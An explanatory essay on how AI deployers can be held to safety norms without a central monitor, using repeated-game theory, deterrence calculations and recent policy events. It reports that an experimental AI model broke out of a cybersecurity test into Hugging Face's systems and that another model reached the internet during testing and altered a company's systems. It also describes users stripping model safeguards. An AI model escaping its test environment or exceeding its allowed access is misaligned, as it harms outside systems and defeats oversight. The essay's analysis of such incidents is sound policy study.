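# Enforcing safety norms among many AI deployers without a central monitor

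## Who deploys AI, what the norms ask, and who can see a breach

An AI deployer is a person or organisation that runs an AI system for its own use or offers it to others, regardless of who trained the model. A bank with a chatbot on its website is a deployer, and so is a student running a downloaded image generator on a gaming computer. Safety norms are shared rules for deployers, such as keeping content filters on. Some are law, but many are not. A breach is a deployer's failure to follow one of these norms.

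No single body watches all deployers, so the norms hold only to the extent that other parties penalise breaches. The company that supplies the model might close an account, a payment firm might stop processing sales, an insurer might refuse cover, or a court might award damages. Any party that can impose such a penalty is a sanctioner. When sanctioners act independently, with no central authority directing them, the penalty is a decentralised sanction. What sanctioners can do depends a good deal on what they can see, which depends largely on where the model runs.

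### Three ways to run a model

Training a large model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers (closed models), while others publish them (open-weight models), which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model.

A business that builds on a closed model usually rents it through an API (application programming interface), which lets the business's software send prompts to the provider's servers and get outputs back. The provider can therefore read the traffic, link it to the business's account, and end the service. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, automatically screens queries for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises.

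A provider's account records can contain little information about its users, though. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the US. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. A provider knows even less about end users when an API deployer sells its own product, because those users have accounts with the deployer and not with the provider. Providers also may not monitor the activity they can see. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement by experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, warned that a closed model loses much of its safety advantage without adequate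 usage monitoring or enforcement of terms.

With open weights, a company other than the developer can load the model on its own servers and sell access. To the deployer, this feels much like any other API. The host takes the provider's place, since it carries the traffic, keeps the accounts and can close them. The developer sees none of this traffic and can't cut off access. Each host decides how much it reads or stores, and a deployer that one host turns away can look for the same weights at another. The business is large. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, where seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. That figure covers only one marketplace and leaves out traffic that goes straight to the big closed providers.

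A deployer can also rent a bare server from a cloud company and load the weights itself. The cloud company knows who pays the bill and can cancel the rental, but it does not usually inspect what its customers run.

When a deployer runs the model on its own machine, outsiders lose even that much knowledge. Nobody else sees the prompts or outputs, the deployer needs no account with anyone, and others can stop the system only by seizing the hardware or cutting its connection. The safeguards that the developer trained into the model remain, but the deployer can remove them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that this can take minutes, and recounts how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not report whether the answer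 was any good.

Most people who run their own models have ordinary reasons. Banks, retailers and software companies like open weights because they want control over cost, where their data is stored and how the model behaves, as PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) explains. Sometimes a less restricted model is also the safer choice. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A sanctioner who treated every weakly filtered model as a sign of bad intent would have punished Hugging Face for investigating an attack on its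 own systems.

### What deployers should do

Rules for developers are not enough, because much of the danger comes from what the deployer builds around the model. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, makes this point to Hall about the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent that can act on its own. An agent that can open someone's files or run code can do far more than answer a dangerous question. Avijit Ghosh, who works on policy at Hugging Face, likewise points to the permissions an agent receives and to the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which it may run, both of which the deployer usually decides.

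Norms for deployers vary by industry and country. These five serve as examples:

- Keep content filters on, and do not strip a model's trained refusals before offering it to the public.
- Refuse requests for sexual images of real people.
- Secure any public endpoint, meaning an internet address at which a model accepts requests, so that strangers cannot use it unchecked.
- Make the operator of an agent reachable. Someone whom the agent pesters, defames or damages should be able to find a responsible human being.
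- Do not let an agent break into other people's computers, whether on purpose or by giving it permissions it did not need.

Some breaches of these norms are easier for outsiders to see than others. Anyone who finds an unsecured endpoint can access it, and a sexual image of a real person often comes to light because somebody circulates it. A missing filter may show only in outputs that outsiders never see. Some deployers will not know that they are in breach. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) discusses research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training when they fine-tuned it (trained it further on their own data). Standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

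### Observable and attributable

A breach is *observable* when someone able to act on it can detect it, and *attributable* when someone can trace it to a particular deployer with enough confidence to justify a sanction. Someone must notice a breach before anyone can trace it, so a breach can be unobservable, observable but not attributable, or both observable and attributable.

| Situation | Example |
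|---|---|
| Seen and traced | An API provider's screening picks up repeated requests for malware, all from one paying account. |
| Seen but not traced | A researcher finds an unfiltered model answering strangers at a public endpoint, and has only a network address. |
| Not seen | A hobbyist strips the safeguards from a downloaded model at home and shows nobody the results. |

The first row is the only one in which a sanctioner can impose a targeted sanction, one that falls only on the deployer responsible. In the second row, there is a breach to punish, but the deployer responsible can't be identified. This row also includes an agent that publishes abuse about a stranger while its operator stays hidden. The third row is the hardest, because even a severe penalty does not deter a deployer who is sure that nobody will look.

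Attributing a breach requires knowing both who the deployer is and what it did, and different parties may hold those facts. A cloud company that rents out a bare server has the customer's name and payment card on file, but if it never learns what the customer runs, it cannot connect that customer to a breach. A person depicted in a fake sexual image can see the breach but does not know which of many services produced it. The model's host may have the prompt in its logs, and the social network has the account that uploaded the picture, but each may be unaware of what the other holds.

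So a breach can be visible to one party and hidden from everyone else, sometimes for weeks. MacCarthy gives a case from 2026 in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during cybersecurity testing, through a testing vendor's misconfiguration, and altered another company's internal systems. Meta put the model on sale through its API on July 9 and disclosed the incident on August 5. For the four weeks in between, customers and insurers who would have reacted had no public information to act on. Whether a breach is observable therefore always depends on who is observing, and it also matters whether that observer can penalize the deployer or will pass the information to someone who can.

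### Why there is no central monitor

Published weights are the first obstacle to having one body see every deployment and act on what it sees. Özcan and colleagues stress that once a developer releases weights, people can download, copy and redistribute them indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall them. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk for this reason. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in the argument, but if its assessment is right, Z.ai can do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

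Bateman and colleagues, whose group included defenders of open release, agreed in 2024 that harms from open-weight models could be irrevocable, and extremely difficult or even impossible to monitor with the technology of the time. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The code therefore steers developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Developers can also write conditions into their licences, but this doesn't let them see who is ignoring those conditions.

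Enforcement is harder still because deployers are in many countries, and each government's authority mostly ends at its own border. How much this matters is disputed. The writer Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that an American ban on an open-weight model would stop only legitimate American firms, because others would have copied the weights within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. In MacCarthy's view, a ban would push a dangerous model into the parts of the internet where stolen credit cards are sold, which ordinary companies don't use.

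MacCarthy seems right about ordinary companies, but the argument concerns the supply of weights, and cutting off supply does not reveal what happens on machines that already hold a copy. MacCarthy also concedes that offshore facilities and customers remain out of reach without international cooperation, especially with China. There was little such cooperation to build on in 2025, when Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for open-weight release among the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The US and the UK also did not sign the declaration from that February's AI summit in Paris, which had 64 signatories.

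The limited central oversight in the United States applies to developers before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2 the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the models. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing.

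In practice the review has more force than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the export controls on Anthropic and OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration approved it in July. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its reading. However, this licensing covers only a developer's release of a model and doesn't let the government see what thousands of deployers then do with it.

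At the end of 2026, outsiders still could not tell whether the review covered open-weight models. In early August the framework defined a covered model as closed-source, according to people who described it for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS relayed a report that the White House was preparing to add open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The text stayed secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. In early November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Chinese developers are another gap because the framework relies on voluntary cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of the firm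 Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

Even if the review covered every open-weight model, it would not monitor deployers. A developer would submit the model with its safeguards in place, and the review would not involve someone who downloaded it the following month and removed the safeguards. Section 4 of the executive order does address users of AI, directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use it to break into computers. But prosecutors can only pursue a break-in that somebody has noticed, and they need a suspect.

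## Working out how large and how certain a sanction must be

A deployer that breaks a safety norm usually gains some amount *g*, in dollars a month. For example, dropping a content filter may attract customers whom competitors turn away, and skipping security work saves wages. The deployer weighs this sure gain against a sanction that would cost it an amount *S* but may never come.

### The basic condition

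Let *q1* be the chance that a deployer in breach receives the sanction in a given month, and let *q0* be the chance that a complying deployer receives it because sanctioners wrongly blame it (false attribution).

A deployer that breaks the norm can expect *g* − *q1* × *S* on top of its ordinary profit. One that complies can expect −*q0* × *S*, because compliance doesn't fully protect it. Complying is at least as good a choice when

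*S* ≥ *g* / (*q1* − *q0*).

Deterrence depends on how much more likely a deployer is to be sanctioned when it breaks a norm than when it complies. A deployer that expects to be blamed whatever it does has little reason to behave well, even if sanctions are frequent and harsh.

For a targeted sanction, *q1* is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of attribution. Suppose 1,000 deployers each run a public service, and researchers test 50 of these services at random every month. An unfiltered service then has a 5% chance of detection each month. If the researchers can identify the operator 40% of the time, *q1* is 2%. Suppose also that 0.5% of compliers are sanctioned by mistake each month and that the breach earns $20,000 a month. The sanction must then be at least $20,000 / (0.02 − 0.005), or about $1.33 million.

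A sanction of 67 times the monthly gain is not excessive. With a 2% chance of being sanctioned each month, the average violator operates for 50 months and earns $1 million before the sanction arrives.

Even a firm that complies has a 0.5% chance each month of losing $1.33 million, an expected cost of about $6,700 a month. A small, compliant firm that makes less than that from its AI service would do better to shut it down.

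The complier's expected cost can also be written as *g* / (*q1*/*q0* − 1), so it depends only on how many times likelier a violator is than a complier to receive the sanction. In the example a violator is four times likelier, and the complier bears a third of *g*. This is useful for comparing improvements:

- Doubling either detection or attribution raises *q1* to 4%. The sanction needed falls to about $571,000 and the complier's expected cost to about $2,900 a month.
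- Cutting false attribution from 0.5% to 0.1% lowers the sanction only to about $1.05 million, but the complier's cost drops to about $1,050 a month.
- Accepting weaker evidence might raise attribution to 60% and false attribution to 1.5%. The gap is still 1.5 percentage points, so the sanction stays at $1.33 million, while the complier's cost triples to $20,000 a month.

The last change would look like progress to anyone who counted only the violators caught.

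If attribution fell to 10% because people could see breaches but rarely trace them, *q1* would be 0.5%, the same as *q0*, and no sanction, however large, would deter the breach. A larger penalty would only do more harm to compliers who are wrongly sanctioned. Sanctions also can't deter a breach that nobody can see, because detection is zero.

### Deployers with little to lose, and too many to check

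Few deployers have $1.33 million to lose. Many small ones would be what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay a court award. If a deployer's savings, equipment and future profits total $50,000, sanctioners can take at most $50,000. With a gap of 1.5 percentage points, that threat adds an expected loss of $750 a month to a breach. It deters breaches that earn less than $750 a month but leaves the $20,000 breach very profitable.

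Better detection alone can't close this gap. If researchers tested every service every month but traced only 40% of breaches, *q1* would be 40% and the required sanction would be about $50,600, still slightly more than the deployer has. Sanctioners would need to improve attribution as well, make the breach less profitable, or sanction someone with more to lose, such as the deployer's host.

Growth causes a different problem. Suppose the number of deployers rises from 1,000 to 10,000 while researchers still test 50 services a month. Detection falls to 0.5% and *q1* to 0.2%. If all mistaken sanctions come from the tests, *q0* also falls tenfold, to 0.05%. The required sanction rises to $13.3 million. A complier's expected cost stays at $6,700 a month, because a complier is less likely to be sanctioned by mistake, but a mistaken sanction is far more ruinous.

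Mistakes from other sources, such as false complaints by competitors, would be worse because they would not become rarer. Suppose false complaints get 0.5% of all deployers sanctioned each month, whether or not they comply, and tests add 0.2 percentage points to a violator's chance of being sanctioned. The sanction would then have to be $10 million to deter the breach, and each compliant deployer would lose an expected $50,000 a month, two and a half times what the breach earns.

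These calculations assume that the sanction arrives in the same month as the breach. A later sanction must be larger, by an amount that depends on the deployer's *discount rate*, which is how much less it values a dollar for each month of delay. At a discount rate of 1% a month, a sanction that arrives a year after the breach must be about $1.5 million to deter as well as an immediate sanction of $1.33 million.

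Discounting matters even more when sanctioners withdraw business instead of collecting money. At a discount rate of 1% a month, a permanent profit of $1 a month is worth about $100 now. Closing an account is therefore a $1.33 million sanction only if the deployer would lose about $13,300 a month indefinitely. A deployer that can open a new account the next day loses very little.

### Detecting a breach and telling deployers apart

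Most decentralised sanctions work by threatening future business, so the theory of *repeated games* fits them best. In these models, the same players face the same choice again and again, and can base each decision on what they saw before. Economists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. A *folk theorem* shows that patient enough players can sustain, as an equilibrium, almost any outcome in which each does better than it would if the others set out to hurt it. Following a costly safety norm could be such an outcome.

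Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a folk theorem for players who can't see one another's actions, only a public outcome that depends partly on those actions and partly on chance. Levin (2006), in a set of lecture notes titled *Repeated Games II*, explains the two statistical conditions behind the result. First, a player's deviation must change the odds of the public outcomes, so that it is detectable. Second, deviations by any two players must change those odds in different ways, so that players can tell them apart.

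The conditions correspond closely to observability and attributability. Suppose two image services could each start producing sexual images of real people. If more such images circulate whenever either service drops its filter, the breach is detectable. If the images look the same whichever service made them, nobody can distinguish one service's breach from the other's, so the breach is observable but not attributable. When the hobbyist removes a model's safeguards at home, the breach doesn't meet even the first condition, because nothing changes in public.

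The theorem, however, needs only a statistical difference, which may be tiny, whereas a payment firm needs enough confidence in a particular case to justify cutting someone off. The economist Alexander Wolitzky, who teaches the theorem at MIT, points out that if signals barely distinguish good behaviour from bad, the swings in future rewards must be very large, and only extremely patient players will care enough about them (Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*). This is the deterrence condition again, in which a small *q1* − *q0* requires a huge *S*.

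Wolitzky uses the example of two business partners, who can each work or shirk, to show why telling players apart is so valuable. If both work, each earns 2. If only one works, the shirker earns 3 and the worker loses 1. If both shirk, they earn nothing. The partners see only whether the project succeeds, which happens with probability *p* if both work and *q* if one shirks.

A bad result is equally strong evidence against both partners. If they respond by punishing both together, each can earn at most 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*). With *p* at 90% and *q* at 70%, that is 1.5, so punishment destroys a quarter of the value of honest work. More patience doesn't raise this limit. With a gain from shirking of 1, the loss equals the complier's expected cost from the previous example, because 1 − *p*, the chance that honest partners get a bad result, is *q0*, and *p* − *q* is the gap *q1* − *q0*.

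If each partner instead has a separate signal with the same odds, whoever gets a bad signal can pay the other a fine of 1/(*p* − *q*), or 5 here. The fine deters shirking. Honest partners pay and receive equally often, so the payments cancel out on average and each earns the full 2. Fines on AI deployers could work the same way if they went into a fund that complying deployers share. Closing an account can't work this way because the deployer's loss doesn't go to anyone else. However, paying fines to competitors gives them a reason to make false accusations.

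### Punishing everyone when the culprit is unknown

If sanctioners can't tell which member of a group broke the norm, they can still threaten the whole group with a *collective sanction*, which penalizes every member for the violation.

The classic model is Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 theory of price wars, which Levin summarises. Firms in a cartel agree to limit output to keep the price up. Each firm chooses its output in private and sees only the market price, which also moves with random demand. If the price falls below a trigger, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the agreement.

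A low price might mean someone cheated or that demand was weak. The firms have to fight the price war in either case, because if they excused low prices, cheating would pay. So price wars break out even when every firm is honest, and the cartel can't earn the full monopoly profit. Lowering the price that triggers a war makes wars rarer but cheating more tempting. Longer wars deter more cheating but also lose the firms more profit.

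A payment company would be using the same kind of threat if it cut off all AI image services for six months after a wave of abusive images. It wouldn't need to know who made the images. But with thousands of services, each might reasonably doubt that its own behaviour affected whether the cut-off happened.

### What changes in a large group

The folk theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues holds the number of players fixed while patience increases, so it doesn't cover cases where the group also grows. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) lets patience, group size and the quality of information all vary at once.

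An earlier result by the same two economists covers a single player. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, showed that in any equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √( *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ).

Here *δ* is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received next period, and 1 − *δ* is the discount rate. Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probability of each signal, relative to how common that signal ordinarily is. Deterring a player requires signals that depend on the player's actions and payoffs that depend on those signals.

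In the running example, the signal is whether sanctioners blame the deployer, which they do 0.5% of the time when it complies and 2% when it breaches. Detectability is 0.015²/0.005 + 0.015²/0.995, or about 0.045. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the formula allows a gain of at most 2.1 times the standard deviation of the deployer's monthly payoff. Deterring a $20,000 breach therefore requires a standard deviation of at least $9,500 a month, even if nobody ever breaks the norm. With 10,000 deployers and still only 50 tests, the required standard deviation is $30,000.

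The 2026 paper's model has *N* players. In each period, every player chooses an action, and each player's outcome depends on that action and on luck, which is independent across players. For example, a careful deployer may still leave a filter off by accident. The public then receives a signal that depends on the outcomes but not directly on what anyone intended.

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the signal by its *channel capacity*, *C*, the information-theory term for the most that the signal could reduce uncertainty about what happened to all the players. An alarm that either rings or stays silent carries at most one bit, however many deployers it covers. A list with a separate yes-or-no entry for each of 1,000 deployers can carry up to 1,000 bits.

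Their impossibility result puts a ceiling on the average gain that a group can deter:

average gain from deviating ≤ *κ* × *ū* × √( *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × *C*/*N* ).

*ū* is the range of possible payoffs in one period, and *κ* depends only on how noisy the outcomes are. Because the players' luck is independent, the information the signal carries about each of them adds up to at most *C*, so the public learns on average at most *C*/*N* about any one player. If this is much smaller than the discount rate, cooperation is impossible, meaning that players on average do roughly what pays best right now. If *C* stays fixed, having a hundred times as many players cuts the ceiling to a tenth.

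It therefore matters a lot whether sanctioners watch a total or keep a separate record for each deployer. A monthly count of AI-assisted frauds is a total, and it doesn't become more informative about each deployer as the number of deployers grows. An API provider's logs for each account do provide more information as accounts are added. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of seller ratings on eBay and Airbnb, which grow with the number of sellers in the same way.

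The ceiling holds even if a neutral mediator receives all the signals and privately advises each player what to do. So a central monitor that only pooled what hosts, banks and victims already knew could not get a group past the ceiling, though pooling may help a group that falls well short of it. Raising the ceiling requires collecting new information.

The ceiling applies to the players' average gain, so a few players can have large temptations without pushing the average above it. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the case of a single seller who is tempted to cut quality and many buyers who are not tempted to do anything wrong. Watching the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. Similarly, if only a handful of hosts stand to profit from serving stripped models, watching those hosts closely may be enough.

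#### Random audits

The paper's second result is that random audits can sustain cooperation. If an auditor checks each player with the same independent probability in every period and publishes the outcome, a folk theorem holds as long as (1 − *δ*) × *N* × log *N* / *C* tends to zero. Apart from the logarithm, this mirrors the condition under which cooperation is impossible, so checking a few random players thoroughly is close to the best way to use scarce information.

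Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this with something like a running account for each player. Over a long block of periods, only that player's own audits raise or lower the balance, and at the start of the next block the group treats the player better or worse accordingly. If an account reaches its limit early, that player has no further reason to comply, and the arrangement breaks down for the rest of the block. With more players, at least one account is more likely to reach its limit early, which is why the logarithm appears.

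The logarithm grows slowly, from 6.9 for 1,000 deployers to 9.2 for 10,000. So when the group grows tenfold, the required audit rate per deployer rises by about a third, and the total number of audits rises about thirteenfold. These figures describe how the requirement scales for very patient players, not how many checks an auditor should run. But they do confirm that 50 tests a month aren't enough for ten times as many deployers.

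The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is an example of separate monitoring. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, this government-approved cartel organises more than 7,000 producers and monitors each one's sales. It can have a violator's premises searched, the syrup impounded and, ultimately, the farm seized. It doesn't threaten to flood the market whenever somebody cheats. But it has government backing, and most parties that could sanction an AI deployer can't search anyone's premises.

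### How collective sanctions fail as a group grows

The remaining result in Sugaya and Wolitzky concerns arrangements in which all the players' payoffs rise and fall together, as in a price war. In a large group, these can support cooperation only if players are extremely patient, because the patience required grows exponentially with the size of the group. Better monitoring doesn't help, since this holds even if the public sees every individual outcome perfectly.

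The best such scheme is a *tail test*, in which sanctioners punish everyone if the number of bad outcomes reaches a threshold. Suppose 1,000 deployers all try to comply, but each makes an innocent error in 1% of months, for an average of ten errors a month. Sanctioners punish all 1,000 if they count 20 or more in a month.

If all 1,000 deployers comply, the chance of 20 or more errors is 0.329%. If one deployer breaks the norm on purpose, making its error certain, the chance rises to 0.684%. The breach matters only when the other 999 deployers make exactly 19 errors (a 0.358% chance) and the deployer would not have erred if it had complied (a 99% chance). Multiplying these probabilities gives the increase of 0.355 percentage points.

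To deter a $20,000 gain, the sanction must be $20,000 / 0.00355, or about $5.6 million, and each of the 1,000 deployers must pay it. A deployer that complies would still have an expected cost of about $18,500 a month, nearly as much as it would gain from a breach. Even if everyone complied, the test would fail about once in 25 years, and each failure would cost the group $5.6 billion.

The tail test in this example always counts correctly, yet it needs more than four times the penalty of the earlier targeted sanction, which caught only 2% of violators a month and sometimes penalized the wrong deployer.

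Comparing other group sizes shows the source of the problem. In every row, each deployer errs by accident 1% of the time and the breach earns $20,000 a month.

| Deployers | Errors that trigger punishment | Increase in the chance of punishment from one breach | Sanction needed on each deployer | Expected monthly cost to each complier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | $22,000 | $2,100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.0035 | $5.6 million | $18,500 |
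| 10,000 | 129 | 0.0009 | $22 million | $63,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | $3.5 × 10²² | $19,800 |

Collective punishment works well among ten deployers. A breach nearly always triggers it, so a modest penalty is enough, and deployers that comply bear less than they would under the targeted sanction. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote a similar observation by David Hume, that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people can't.

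With 10,000 deployers, sanctioners have only bad choices. A threshold of 129 errors keeps the chance of punishment close to what it was with 1,000 deployers, but one breach now raises that chance so little that the penalty must quadruple, and deployers who comply can expect to lose three times what a breach earns. Raising the threshold to 200, the same 2% of the group as before, brings their expected loss back down. But one deployer's conduct would then have almost no effect on whether the threshold is reached, so the penalty would have to be hundreds of millions of times the world's yearly output.

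Accidental errors make it hard to discipline a large group with a single alarm that rings whenever anyone breaks the norm. Without such errors, the alarm could discipline a group of any size, because each member would know that its own breach would set it off. But if each of 1,000 deployers has a 1% chance of breaking the norm by accident in a given month, the alarm would ring in more than 99.99% of months.

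### Where real deployers depart from the models

The assumption that AI deployers most obviously violate is that errors are independent. Thousands of them may rent the same model, and a faulty update from its provider can weaken all their filters in the same week. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if errors are independent only between groups of *K* players, the impossibility result holds with *K* × *C* in place of *C*. If everyone's errors may be linked, the ceiling no longer falls as the group grows. Linked errors therefore weaken the proof that large groups can't cooperate, though they don't show that such groups can. They also make a tail test less fair, since one bad update could produce all 20 errors in a month when every deployer did its best. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave for later work whether some version of the results survives with linked errors.

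The assumption that players are patient is just as doubtful. The models have a fixed set of players who expect to keep playing. That may describe a company with a brand and long contracts, but not someone who plans to run an unfiltered image service for three months and has no reputation to protect. Such a person is the most likely to break the norm.

The random-audit result also requires that the signals be public and that each concern only one player. A model's provider could in principle supply such signals about deployers who use its API, but there may be nothing to audit when a model runs on a private machine. Even a known breach can stay private for weeks, as the one involving Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did. The impossibility result doesn't require public signals, so it still holds when information is dispersed. As Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 8*, models of *community enforcement*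 are used to study when a group can still cooperate even though each player sees only its own dealings.

The positive result also requires that the gain from a breach stay within limits as the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that this condition fails for price competition in a market that grows with the number of firms, since one firm can undercut the rest and take the whole market. Some AI norms may have the same problem. If 1,000 services refuse to make sexual images of real people, the one service that agrees could get all the customers who want them, and it earns more as more of the others comply. In that case *g* isn't fixed at $20,000, and a sanction large enough when half the market ignored the norm may be too small when nearly everyone follows it.

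Finally, some deployers won't respond to incentives at all. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, studied large groups in which some members always act the same way. If those members never contribute to a shared good, and not contributing leaves them better off than the average member, voluntary contributions collapse, even when the group can reward exactly those who contribute. Penalties on those who refuse can prevent this. For AI deployers, this suggests that safety badges and discounts for good behaviour will not be enough if some operators are set on ignoring the norm. Sanctioners will need a penalty they can impose without the operator's consent, and they will need to know whom to penalise.

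## Wording a norm so that outsiders can recognise a breach

Sanctioners who know what a deployer did may still disagree about whether it was wrong. Suppose a norm requires image services to "use AI responsibly", and one service turns holiday photos of real women into lingerie shots. Its hosting provider may see no breach, while its payment firm may see an obvious one. The app store may want to know whether the women agreed. If only the payment firm acts, the service looks for another one.

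A vague norm also hurts deployers that try to comply, because one sanctioner may object to what the others accept. Vagueness therefore lowers *q1*, the chance that a violator is sanctioned, and raises *q0*, the chance that a complier is sanctioned.

### Why sanctioners need a common classification

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can enforce rules without a government by refusing to deal with wrongdoers or damaging their reputations, but only if people share a scheme for deciding what deserves punishment. Their argument rests on a mathematical model from 2012.

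The model has one seller and two buyers who deal with it repeatedly. Sometimes the seller can save money at one buyer's expense, perhaps by using a slower delivery firm. Both buyers can see what the seller did, but a late delivery might ruin one business and barely inconvenience another, so neither buyer can work out what the other counts as cheating.

Suppose a seller has two buyers, each paying $60 for goods worth $100 to it. Proper delivery costs the seller $35 per buyer, and everyone values a dollar next period at 90 cents today. The seller saves $35 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer boycotts the seller for the next period, the seller loses $25 in profit, worth $22.50 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers boycott, the loss is worth $45 today, which is more than the seller saved.

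The second buyer has no obvious reason to join, since nobody cheated it and a boycott costs it money. Hadfield and Weingast's answer is that joining protects its own future. If it keeps buying, the seller and the other buyer will conclude that it no longer considers the shared scheme worth enforcing, and the seller can then cheat both of them without fear. In the simplest case, a buyer gains from joining when

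*r* ≥ (1 − *δ*) × [(1 − *θ*) × *V* − *P*] / (*δ* × *θ* × *V*).

*V* is the value of the goods, *P* the price and *δ* the discount factor. *θ* is the chance in each period that the seller could profit by cheating this buyer, and *r* is the fraction of such cheating that also counts as wrong under the shared scheme.

If *θ* is 10%, a boycott costs the buyer $30 in expected profit. Full protection from cheating would save it $10 a period, worth $90 in total from the next period onwards. So the buyer should join if the scheme condemns at least a third of what the buyer regards as cheating. If the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the other buyer won't join, the required share rises to about 42%.

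Sanctioners don't need to share the same values. A payment firm that dislikes all sexual images and a host that objects only to non-consensual ones could both enforce a norm against sexual images of real people, as long as it covers enough of what each cares about.

Sanctioners need someone to settle what the norm means, a role Hadfield and Weingast call *authoritative stewardship*. The steward explains its decisions publicly, applies the same reasoning to everyone, and changes its rules slowly enough for people to predict how it would decide a new case. It doesn't punish or watch anyone, so a group of sanctioners could have a central interpreter without a central monitor.

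In the model, however, the scheme has to benefit only those whose help the boycott requires. If hosts and payment firms can punish image services without help from the women depicted in fake sexual images, nothing in the model guarantees that the norm will protect those women.

The model proves that such an arrangement is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Both buyers in the model are also potential victims, whereas an image service rarely harms the payment firm that handles its sales. The payment firm may need another reason to act, such as a law or bad publicity.

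#### Groups without a common classification

Some groups cooperate without an official interpreter. Hadfield and Weingast cite Robert Ellickson's research on ranchers in Shasta County, California, who resolved their disputes without relying on law, and experiments in which people punished bad behaviour at their own expense. Such cases suggest that the argument for an official interpreter applies mainly to groups whose members disagree about what is wrong. If everyone already has the same idea of cheating, customs can be enough. Neighbouring ranchers may share such an idea, but hosts, banks and app stores in dozens of countries are unlikely to.

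Even one company can struggle to classify similar cases the same way. Hugging Face removed several models that produced audio of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder who removed one said making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of a separate piece of software, and impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. But the site kept hosting models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice.

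Hugging Face had a written rule in this case, so writing one down is not enough. Another host that wanted to follow Hugging Face's example could not have known whether the norm banned all impersonations or only those of some politicians.

### Outputs, internal practice and intent

Norms on outputs are usually the easiest for outsiders to check, because they don't need to know why anyone built the tool. If the norm is "does not return sexual images of real people", a tester can ask the tool for one. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

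Norms about outputs suit a running service better than a file of weights. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* is about models that users had re-uploaded from Civitai, another model-sharing site. A model that reproduces an actress's face can make an ordinary portrait or pornography, so a ban on sexual content doesn't clearly cover the model itself. A ban on models of real people would be easier to apply, since a host could compare the model's name and sample images with the person. But it would also remove models that people use for portraits or satire.

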